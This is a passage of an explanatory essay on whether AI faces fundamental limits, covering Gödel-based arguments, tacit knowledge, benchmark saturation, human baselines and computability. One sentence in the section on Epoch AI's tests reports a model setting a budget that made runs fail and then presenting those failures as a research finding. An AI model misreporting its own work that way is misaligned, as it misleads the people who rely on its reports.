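# Are there fundamental limits on what AI can do?

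## What would count as a limit on what AI can do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. People have argued about what such machines could never do for as long as the field has existed. Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, reviewed the objections of his day, including claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". X included learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which was useful for one narrow job and nearly all of which had very little storage.

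He also discussed an objection based on a theorem in mathematical logic. The theorem is that any given computer will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all, however long it runs. People use the word "limit" for both theorems like this and guesses based on older machines, but a better machine can refute only the guesses.

### Where a limit can lie

Some limits come from the task itself. Nobody can correctly call more than half the tosses of a fair coin in the long run, because the information needed to predict them isn't available. Statisticians use the term "irreducible error" for the error that no predictor can eliminate using the available information.

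Other limits come from computation itself. Some problems have a definite answer in every case, but no single program can find it in all cases. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

A limit can also belong to one method. Current AI systems usually write out intermediate text, a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how they do without it, on 43 sets of test questions. Leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then got about half the answers right on questions that take people roughly three minutes. Compare the older GPT-5 when it could write out its reasoning and use tools: it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a professional about two and a quarter hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of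 Frontier AI Models*. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its tasks are mostly software work, so the two figures compare only roughly.)

Finally, a shortage of computing power, data or money can limit what AI can do. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A laboratory with a thousandth of that computing power could not have built the same models by the same method. Price also matters after training, since a model may be able to do a job but cost more to run than the job is worth.

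A principled limit follows from logic, mathematics, physics or the task itself, so more effort or money cannot remove it. The coin and the halting problem are examples. A practical limit comes from present methods, computing power, data or cost, and it can change. Resource limits are mostly practical, although physics limits how much any machine can compute.

The limits that cause confusion are limits of a method. A theorem about one AI design will always be true, but engineers can change the design, and the theorem then no longer applies to what they have built.

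### Three claims that people run together

"AI cannot do this" may mean that AI cannot do it perfectly, that AI cannot do it as well as human experts, or that today's systems cannot do it. These claims need different evidence. For example, a proof can show that no program can detect every infinite loop in every other program. But human programmers miss infinite loops too, and the proof does not show whether programs are better or worse than they are at finding them.

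In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) presents two established results as strict bounds on "algorithmic intelligence". The first is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove or refute every statement in it. The second, from chaos theory, is that in some systems small measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless. Ganguly claims no new theorem, but sets out what the two results imply together and links them to the trouble AI has with long chains of reasoning. Both bounds are real, but the link is much weaker, because incompleteness concerns statements that a system can never settle, and can't be used to estimate how often a model will make mistakes on a problem that has an ordinary proof.

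*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that for any AI system that is both accurate and trusted, there are problems that people can solve and the system cannot. But this is a worst-case result based on specially constructed problems, and the paper states that such a system "could still solve a vast number of interesting instances". It also states that it is not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall. The proof is compatible with AI outperforming experts on every exam that people actually set.

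Claims about today's systems go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026, the best models struggled to beat *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game. Six months later, they won more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Bounds that apply to people as well

Many principled limits apply to people as well as machines. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theorems relevant to the field, includes Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining ranked votes can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, whether a committee or a computer uses it. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, collects bounds of this kind from computing, physics and the theory of evidence, and argues that they hold for every agent, evolved or engineered. If certain search problems have no fast general method, then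 neither people nor machines can find one, and no agent can recover the traces of a past event once they are gone, however intelligent it is.

None of this is a reason to expect AI to stay below people. Suppose that chance makes 80% the best possible score on some forecasting task. If experts score 65%, a machine could beat them by up to 15 points, and if they score 79%, by at most one. The bound limits only how far a machine could surpass the experts. Raye thinks the bounds are severe but still leave a great deal of room above the human level.

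To show that AI must remain inferior to humans, one therefore has to find a limit that applies to programs but not to human minds. Turing made this point in reply to the objection from logic. He wrote that its supporters had established that every machine has limitations, but had only asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has none. The fact that a system learned from human work does not by itself establish such a limit either, since a learner can sometimes surpass its teachers.

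### Comparing AI with experts

Whether AI matches experts depends on which experts it is compared with and what they were allowed to do. A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to give the uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

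Whether a model has reached "expert level" can depend on how the experts are scored. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists with doctoral-level training scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or 74% not counting mistakes that the specialists themselves recognised. The best model in late 2023 scored 39%. A model scoring 70% would have been above expert level by the first figure and below it by the second, though the choice hardly mattered here because models passed both within about a year.

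Access to tools can matter more. Margondai and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 very difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the study barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. Their score is therefore a poor measure of what a hospital can do, though a fair one of what a generalist can diagnose from memory.

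Whether AI agents outperform people can depend on how much time both have for a task. In a comparison on AI research engineering published in 2025, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

The human baseline also depends on whether we count one person or many. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, but essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. An AI scoring 80% would therefore be above the average for a single attempt but below the group's score of close to 100%.

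*TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill in planning experiments, shows how much work it takes to set a demanding human baseline. Its developers recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the topics and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task. They had the same computing and time budgets as the AI and the same AI model to write their code, but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The baseline was the best human attempt, which is harder to beat than the average.

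METR uses its baselines differently, to measure how long each task takes a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They are new to each task, however, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the measured horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizons' growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

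### Why scores flatten

Scores on a test with a maximum must flatten near the top, even if the systems taking it keep improving. If each new generation of models made half as many mistakes as the last, scores out of 100 might run 60, 80, 90, 95, 97.5, and the curve would flatten despite steady progress. Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors in the answer key.

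Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 such tests, or benchmarks, and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the leading models score near the top of the observed range and the test can no longer tell them apart. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R, and compute a saturation index

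S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the leaders bunch together. Take a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. The method deliberately treats the 10,000 questions as if they were 100 (the square root), so that very large tests do not dominate. The uncertainty is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and S is about 0.78, which they class as high. Give every question its full weight and S drops almost to zero. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice and found that it barely disturbs the order of the benchmarks but moves most of them into a different class, so "nearly half" is a soft number.

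Sometimes the leading models cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The cause may be a weakness the models share, noise, or a flaw in the test, and new methods have ended such plateaus before. A plateau is therefore poor evidence for a limit on AI until someone has ruled out two other explanations, the highest score the test allows and the methods currently popular.

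### How current systems work

The debate centres on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. After enough repetitions over an enormous quantity of writing, the model can continue almost any text. It answers a question by producing one piece, adding it to the text and running the calculation again to produce the next.

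Most language models use a design called the transformer, which processes all parts of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps the model can do in a row before it must produce its next piece of text. A longer chain of thought allows more successive steps, because each piece the model writes becomes part of its input and the layers run again. This is why the models dropped to three-minute questions when researchers took the chain away.

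Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes instead of showing it examples to copy. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful reasoning more likely. This method has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the results. It is harder to apply where nobody can define success exactly, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

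An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Engineers build one by connecting a model to a program called a scaffold, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before each evaluation, because a poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model fail.

### What they could do in December 2026

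Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several unrelated tasks. One was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this, but the model read the code of the two apps that control the device and wrote six working games at the first attempt. It also built a website that recreated a notoriously hard literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941, covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors and thought the job would have taken people months. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model fixed these problems only after Mollick complained. Mollick concluded that the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer.

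Employers' standards are stricter. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on real tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria that a human employee would face, but their work on every task would have been sent back for revision or thrown out. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that the newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

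AI models also score far below the maximum on new tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. The top score was 12% when the benchmark launched on 1 November and 19.3% by the end of the month, though safety filters lowered some models' scores.

Most of these accounts find AI weakest at judgment, but that is improving too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, but that some newer models had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

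## Can human minds do something that no program could?

AI's weakness at judgment may be temporary. But some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that people have abilities no program could ever have. Their most precise argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted at the start, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a machine to check every step. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the counting numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

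The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes two results about any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic. There are statements in the system's language that it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that a sentence about numbers could also describe proofs. He could then write, for a system F, a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove G. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check proofs. But G means that no such proof exists, so F would have proved a contradiction. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

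G is out of reach only for F. Anyone can add it to the axioms, and the enlarged system then proves it in one step, though the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own. The reasoning also depends on an assumption. It establishes only that

if F is consistent, then G is true,

and F can prove that much itself. What F cannot prove is that F is consistent. For the theorem to separate people from machines, people must be able to supply this premise where the machine cannot.

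### Turing's objection and Lucas's argument

Turing put the difficulty in terms of machines that answer questions. Take a machine M, and build a second machine D that works out how M would reply to the question "Will D ever answer yes?" D answers yes if M's reply is no, and otherwise never answers yes. Whichever reply M gives is then wrong. If M never replies, D never answers yes, so an onlooker can see that the right reply was no. (This is a close relative of the halting problem.)

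Turing thought the onlooker's feeling of superiority was genuine but not very important. People often give wrong answers themselves, and the onlooker has beaten only one machine. Another machine might answer the question about D correctly, and there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine has only finitely many types of operation and starts from finitely many assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, whatever the machine can assert corresponds to a theorem of a formal system. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence. The machine cannot produce this sentence as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true, so Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine.

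Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which someone who believes the mind is a machine moves first. The believer names a particular machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. Adding that sentence to the machine produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. The believer might build in a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever, but a finite rule must specify that procedure, so the improved machine also has a sentence it cannot prove. Lucas doesn't need to beat all machines at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular one.

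Lucas conceded that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he described the question on which it fails as niggling and even trivial. One such question was enough for him, because he only wanted to show that minds and machines differ. So even if he is right, AI could outperform every mathematician on every theorem that anyone wants to prove. He also allowed that engineers might some day build a very complicated device that answers Gödel's question correctly, but he would call it a mind and no longer a machine.

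### Can people tell that they are consistent?

Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence. But a program that is given Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can prove the sentence too. For Lucas's argument to work, a person must be able to recognise that every consistent machine is consistent, including machines as complicated as a brain.

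Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asked what we should expect if a sound system F, one that proves only truths, captured all our reasoning. F could prove that its Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent, but it could not prove that F is consistent. So if we were given a full description of F, we should expect to be unable to tell whether it was consistent. This is not paradoxical, and people are in roughly the same position with enormous programs.

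The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts a related point that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made in 1967. A person must understand a system in detail to write down its Gödel sentence, and people may be machines too complicated for people to understand that well. Lucas replied that colleagues and computers could help him. They could help him write out the sentence, but he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

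Lucas knew that he needed this premise. "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are," he wrote. He argued that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, and that a mind can therefore reasonably assert it. But an assumption we need may still be false. A program could also assume its own consistency without proof, just as we do.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, but people who contradict themselves do not go on to assert every statement, and they withdraw a claim when somebody shows them the contradiction.

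This is a fair description of careful people, but they can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Lucas himself mentioned the early theory of sets, which was deeply embedded in how people ordinarily think but turned out to be inconsistent.

### Machines that make mistakes

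Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems that list theorems and never retract one. A language model makes errors, and it can print a Gödel sentence, its negation, or text unrelated to mathematics. Its raw output is therefore not a consistent system, so the theorem does not apply to it, though the errors do not make the model better at mathematics.

Lucas anticipated such machines. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested one that would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, a false statement that would never lead to a contradiction. He added that if the machine chose its new axioms by definite rules, he could construct a Gödel sentence for those rules too.

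The first objection is sound, though a person making provisional guesses runs the same risk. The second is weaker than it looks. Lucas requires, in a footnote, that a program could list the statements the machine accepts. A self-correcting machine eventually settles on some beliefs, but there may be no way to list them, because it may never be clear that a given belief is final. Lucas's method, as it stands, therefore does not apply to such a machine.

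Some logicians object to an earlier step in the argument, which treats a machine as a formal system. A computer produces strings of symbols, and people decide which string stands for which statement. A machine that cannot produce a certain sentence under one code may well produce it under another, so a machine has no single Gödel sentence.

Lucas also wrote that "any rational being could follow Goedel's argument". Computers can at least check it. According to *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), Natarajan Shankar began work on computer-checked proofs of the theorems in 1986, and several other researchers have continued it. Machines can therefore handle the part of Lucas's argument that consists of proof. The rest depends on his trust that a system is consistent, and he has no proof of that either.

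### Sentences that people cannot assert

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes from this that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

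The example uses loose English where Gödel used arithmetic, and philosophers have disputed the comparison. But it does show that a person, like a machine, can be unable to assert a truth about themselves that others can easily assert.

Another reply is that a person makes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and a program could contain them all. Lucas objected that this confuses what a person happens to do with what a person could do. He may be right where a theory of the mind is concerned, but the reply has some force when comparing task performance, because every examination and every career is finite. For any finite list of correct answers, there is a program that produces it, although knowing this doesn't help an engineer find that program.

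### Penrose's two attempts

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), with a version close to Lucas's that used Turing's theorem. It met the same objections. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he offered a new one, which tries to avoid having to inspect a complicated system and judge it sound. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof that I could find beyond doubt.
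2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Add to F the statement "I am F" and call the result F′. On the supposition, F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just established it, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my methods after all.

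Chalmers considered this much better than the earlier arguments but located the trouble in step 2, where the speaker is certain of being sound. He showed that this certainty causes a contradiction by itself, whether or not the speaker is a machine. Take a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". If I believed H, I would notice that I believed it, so I would believe both that I believe H and that I do not. I can work this out in advance, so I know that if I am consistent, I do not believe H, and H is therefore true. Now suppose I am certain that I am consistent. Then I conclude that H is true, so I believe H, and I have contradicted myself.

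This argument does not involve computation. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt. Penrose had derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that he was a formal system and that he knew himself to be sound, and had mistakenly rejected the first instead of the second.

In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) argued that a reasoner can trust itself if it limits its official claims to statements that a particular computation never halts. The sentence H is not of that form, so the paradox does not arise. His example was an imaginary reasoner that asserts such statements when, and only when, they are true, and it can safely believe in its own soundness.

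This shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but the imaginary reasoner is right by definition, and no computer could do what it does. The critics had asked whether human mathematicians are similarly reliable, even in principle and even on this narrow class. Penrose replied that mathematicians' individual mistakes are correctable and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this far too vague, since mathematicians had presumably thought Kempe's proof unassailable for eleven years. Penrose's own book contained an error about what Gödel had originally proved, which he acknowledged and corrected in later printings. The error did not affect his main argument and was the kind of correctable mistake he had in mind, but he was unaware of it when he wrote the book.

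Penrose went on to claim that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. He looked for them in quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If he were right, digital computers would face a principled limit on mathematical performance, though a machine that used the same physics might not. Stanley Klein objected that such effects would be hard to find in nerve cells before they fire, because the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy. Chalmers added that readers who are not convinced by the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept the physics.

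Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but Koellner stresses that Gödel did not argue that his theorems alone show that the mind cannot be mechanised.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) raises a different objection to the argument. It holds that Gödel's sentence "F is consistent", which covers all derivations at once, demands more than consistency itself does. The paper asks instead for a procedure that takes any given derivation and proves that it does not end in a contradiction. It finds that Peano arithmetic can verify such a procedure for its own derivations. Gödel's second theorem still holds for his sentence, but if the paper's reading of consistency is right,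 machines can prove their own consistency in the sense that matters, which Lucas and Penrose assumed they could not.

Even opponents of human-level AI sometimes grant that the argument is inconclusive. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay from Against Professional Philosophy that rejects the idea that the mind is a computer, presents the argument in its strongest modern form but says that it "hinges on strong epistemic assumptions about ideal human mathematical insight". Because those assumptions are about ideal mathematicians, the case that any actual mathematician can do something no program could is weaker still.

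### Skills that nobody can put into words

A more everyday argument concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill or understanding that people cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face or keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how. The idea remains popular. *AI can't have tacit knowledge* (Akileish R, 2026) uses Polanyi's remark to reassure office workers that AI cannot replace them.

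The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Dreyfus argued that people mostly do not think this way. In his view, a skilled person responds to a whole situation at once, without consulting rules, and could not list the rules if asked.

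Programmers ran into trouble when they tried to write everyday knowledge as rules. When a robot moves a box into another room, it must assume that the walls have kept their colour and the other furniture has stayed where it was, but nobody can write out everything that did not change. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Rules also need endless exceptions. "To get somewhere, walk there" fails if the place is overseas or the traveller has a broken leg.

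The largest attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. After 40 years it had about 25 million entries but still did not give programs the background knowledge they needed to be experts. This is good evidence that Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI. His critique applies less easily to systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to write down their rules.

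The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks that the objection survives the change of method. His book *Turing's Mistake* (2026), which came out in July, argues that machines can never have the tacit knowledge on which human intelligence depends. The publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas that Denning says "elude machine learning":

- common sense
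- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture

Denning argues that machines cannot acquire people's tacit knowledge because of what he calls the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone or something has encoded in a physical form. People cannot say what their tacit knowledge consists of, or even what to measure in the body to find it, so Denning concludes that nobody can encode it. His example is a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a beginner how to play beautifully.

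People learn to play the violin by listening, copying, trying again and taking correction, without the teacher ever putting the whole skill into words. So people can pass on tacit knowledge without stating it. For a machine, the equivalent of a lesson is a collection of examples to copy or a reward for doing well. Someone has to encode only the examples or the reward, and a microphone or camera can do much of that.

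Language models already have skills of this kind. Most English speakers say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus", but few could state the rule. Language models learned to get patterns like this right from examples in training, without a programmer entering a rule. Programs that taught themselves board games even acquired skills that no human player had.

Denning partly concedes the point when he writes that neural networks will create a machine form of tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to understand. If so, the representation problem does not prevent a computer from holding knowledge that nobody has put into words. Denning still claims that the machine's knowledge will be alien to ours. That may be true and may matter a good deal for safety, but a machine can still use alien knowledge to make a correct diagnosis or a good translation.

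He also says that a robot violinist could not grasp how a musician feels when playing or how an audience feels when listening, because it has no biological body. Whether the robot would play worse is a separate question, which researchers could test by having listeners judge recordings without knowing which violinist is the robot.

The argument is stronger as a description of what the data lacks. Written text contains little about how hard to grip a wet glass or why two departments in a particular office don't cooperate. A system that has never handled a glass or worked in that office has had no chance to learn these things. This limit is practical, and engineers can reduce it by collecting recordings or letting the system practise.

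Machines still fall short of people in some physical skills, but they are closing the gap by learning from practice. In 2023 a drone from the University of Zurich, trained largely in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A table tennis robot that Google DeepMind described in 2024 won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and about half the intermediate players, and lost to every advanced player. Both machines learned by reinforcement learning rather than from written instructions, repeating a narrow task many times under controlled conditions.

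AI has been slower to become competent at a broad range of physical tasks than at tasks on a screen. Critics of AI now point to jobs such as minding children in an unfamiliar house, caring for an infirm person, or driving across streams and around fallen trees without a map. Such work combines many skills, and it is harder to simulate or score than a race. Practice is also dangerous when mistakes can hurt someone. These are serious obstacles to training, but they would exist even if tacit knowledge could be encoded.

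### Does a machine need a model of the mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim of impossibility, that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence even at the level of a crow. They think Dreyfus was right, but they want a mathematical argument where he relied on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger.

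They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world at least about as well as people do. They argue that the only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and they say no one can build such a model for a complex system like the brain. They conclude that AGI is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is.

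They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, one whose behaviour depends on a long history and does not settle into averages that a statistician could use. They regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest examples. According to Against Professional Philosophy, the 2025 edition also gives a central place to computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that for many systems, nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running them.

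Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, answered the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He noted that "cannot" may mean either that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but he thought they gave evidence only for the first, along with the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no breakthrough will come. They compare their result to the proof about the halting problem, but that proof shows that assuming a solution leads to a contradiction, and they have nothing similar. Rapaport concluded that they have shown, at most, that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

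Landgrebe and Smith argue against settling for an approximate model because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. In a system where errors double every second, an initial error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity being measured after about 20 seconds, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Error growth like this would make it impossible to forecast a particular person's exact words next Tuesday. But a person in a conversation listens and responds instead of making such a forecast, and each new remark corrects whatever they had wrongly expected. An AI system in a conversation also receives each new remark as it comes.

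Irreducibility also doesn't show that human minds can do something no program could. If the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it, its behavior is hard to predict, but people may still be able to build and run it. Engineers often cannot tell what a large program will do until they run it.

Rapaport's other objection is to the premise that AGI requires an emulation. He says one program simulates another if it produces the same results by any means, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. For example, two programs that sort the same list by different steps simulate each other without emulating each other. Most AI researchers only want the results. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

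Perfection is also the wrong standard. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars would need the sort of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport asks why, since human drivers lack it, and suggests comparing how many serious accidents self-driving cars and human drivers have. People cope with a complex world using models that leave out nearly everything, and he argues that they could not act at all otherwise, because the detail would overwhelm them.

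Language provides the clearest test. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that nobody could "even begin to collect" the data to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. Developers have since trained networks that hold long conversations on almost any subject, without using a mathematical model of the brain, though whether this amounts to mastery is debatable. In 2023, Rapaport denied that such systems understand what they are saying and doubted that statistical learning alone would be enough for AGI. He listed memory, reasoning and planning among the things they lacked, but saw no proof that any of these was beyond computation.

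Recent AI systems make the emulation premise hard to defend for most intellectual tasks. The model that wrote six games for Mollick's keyboard did not need to reproduce a human nervous system, and neither do models that answer graduate science questions. Where these systems fall short of employees, as in Epoch AI's tests, the faults are things like a badly chosen budget, which people can describe and correct without a theory of the brain.

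Negotiators and therapists have to anticipate what a particular person will do, so their work requires a model of that person's mind. Even in these jobs, a machine only has to do as well as a human expert, and no expert has ever had a complete model of anyone.

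## Which problems are too hard for any computer?

Some problems may be too hard for both people and programs, even if programs could in principle do everything people can. Two branches of mathematics deal with such problems. Computability theory covers what a program can do with unlimited time and memory, and complexity theory covers how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger.

### Problems with no general method

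No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop on a given input. To prove this, suppose there were a program H that always determined this correctly. We could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output says it will do. H is wrong about D, so no such program can exist.

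Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. Given a program's text, D does the opposite of what that program's diagonal cell records. D therefore differs from every row, even though the table was supposed to include every program.

H would have been extremely useful. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception. Anyone with H could settle the conjecture by checking whether this program ever stops.

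A generalisation of the halting theorem, called Rice's theorem, shows that for any interesting question about what programs do, no program can answer correctly for every program. Raye infers that one superintelligence could not, in general, work out what another would do except by simulating it. Prediction may still be possible in particular cases. In the 2000s, researchers at Microsoft built a tool called Terminator, which proved that many routines in Windows device drivers always finish. This was possible because the tool could give up on difficult cases and the programmers had meant their routines to finish. Engineers who want an AI system to be predictable can likewise write it in a form that is easy to check.

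### P, NP and NP-hard

For many other problems, a method exists but takes too long. A method that needs n³ steps for an input of size n takes 216,000 steps when n is 60. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10¹⁸, and adding one more item to the input doubles that number.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. Computer scientists call such methods efficient. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes". *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does in an instant.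 But nobody knows a way to find such a group much faster than trying every possible group.

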